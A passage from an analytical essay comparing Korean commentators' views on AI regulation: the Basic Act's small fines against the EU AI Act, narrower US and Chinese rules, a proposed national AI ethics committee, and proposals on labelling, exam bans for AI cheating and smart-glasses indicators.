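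Chang and Lee both favour assessment but would use it differently. Lee's version depends on companies wanting to improve. Many exporters will, because they have to satisfy foreign regulators. But it offers much less to a job applicant rejected by a careless company's algorithm, who needs a right to an explanation whether or not the company welcomes advice.

Jeon made a broader criticism, telling Park that Korea had almost no AI regulation compared with the United States and China, and that the Basic Act's penalties were trivial compared with those of the EU and others. Jeon has a strong case on penalties. The act as passed caps fines at 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), while the EU's AI Act allows up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

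Comparing Korea with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is less straightforward. Jeon cites American states that stop chatbots from giving children sexual material or information about self-harm, and China's requirement to label AI-generated content. Jeon also cites a ban on AI in New York State's elementary and middle schools, but probably means New York City, whose school district announced such a ban in September 2026, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Several of these restrictions are local or narrow, while Korea has a national framework law. Jeon also acknowledges that some Chinese rules exist to prevent criticism of the government, so more rules do not necessarily mean more safety.

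Jeon's remedy is a national AI ethics committee under the prime minister's office, to act as a control tower. Korea already had official bodies for AI. In 2024 Lee expected a new national AI committee to coordinate research, industry, ethics and safety, and the government launched one that September. Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, headed by Kim Myung-joo, who had commented on Lee's draft. Kim took part in a forum in Seoul on 7 October 2026 (Jeong Hyeon-jeong, 2026, *AI 도입보다 중요한 건 신뢰”…서울형 AI 윤리 해법 찾는다*), where speakers called for officials to examine risks before adopting AI, watch for problems while it runs and use what they find to improve the rules. Lee had urged a similar move from principles to practice two years earlier. The best argument for Jeon's committee is that a body responsible for promoting the AI industry has reason to be lenient with it, though an ethics committee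 without legal powers could be just as ineffective.

Lee and Jeon are closer on the rules themselves than this suggests. Jeon would begin with voluntary guidelines and reserve the law for serious abuses, such as sexual deepfakes and killer robots. Lee's caution applies to requirements that only Korean companies would have to meet. Labelling AI-generated content is not such a requirement, because companies already have to do it in China. Jeon's proposal to bar students who cheat with AI from the entrance exam for ten years would also be compatible with Lee's advice, because it would cost Korean exporters nothing. A Korean rule that smart glasses must light up or make a sound when switched on is harder to reconcile with that advice, because manufacturers would have to make a separate version for Korea unless other countries adopted the rule too.
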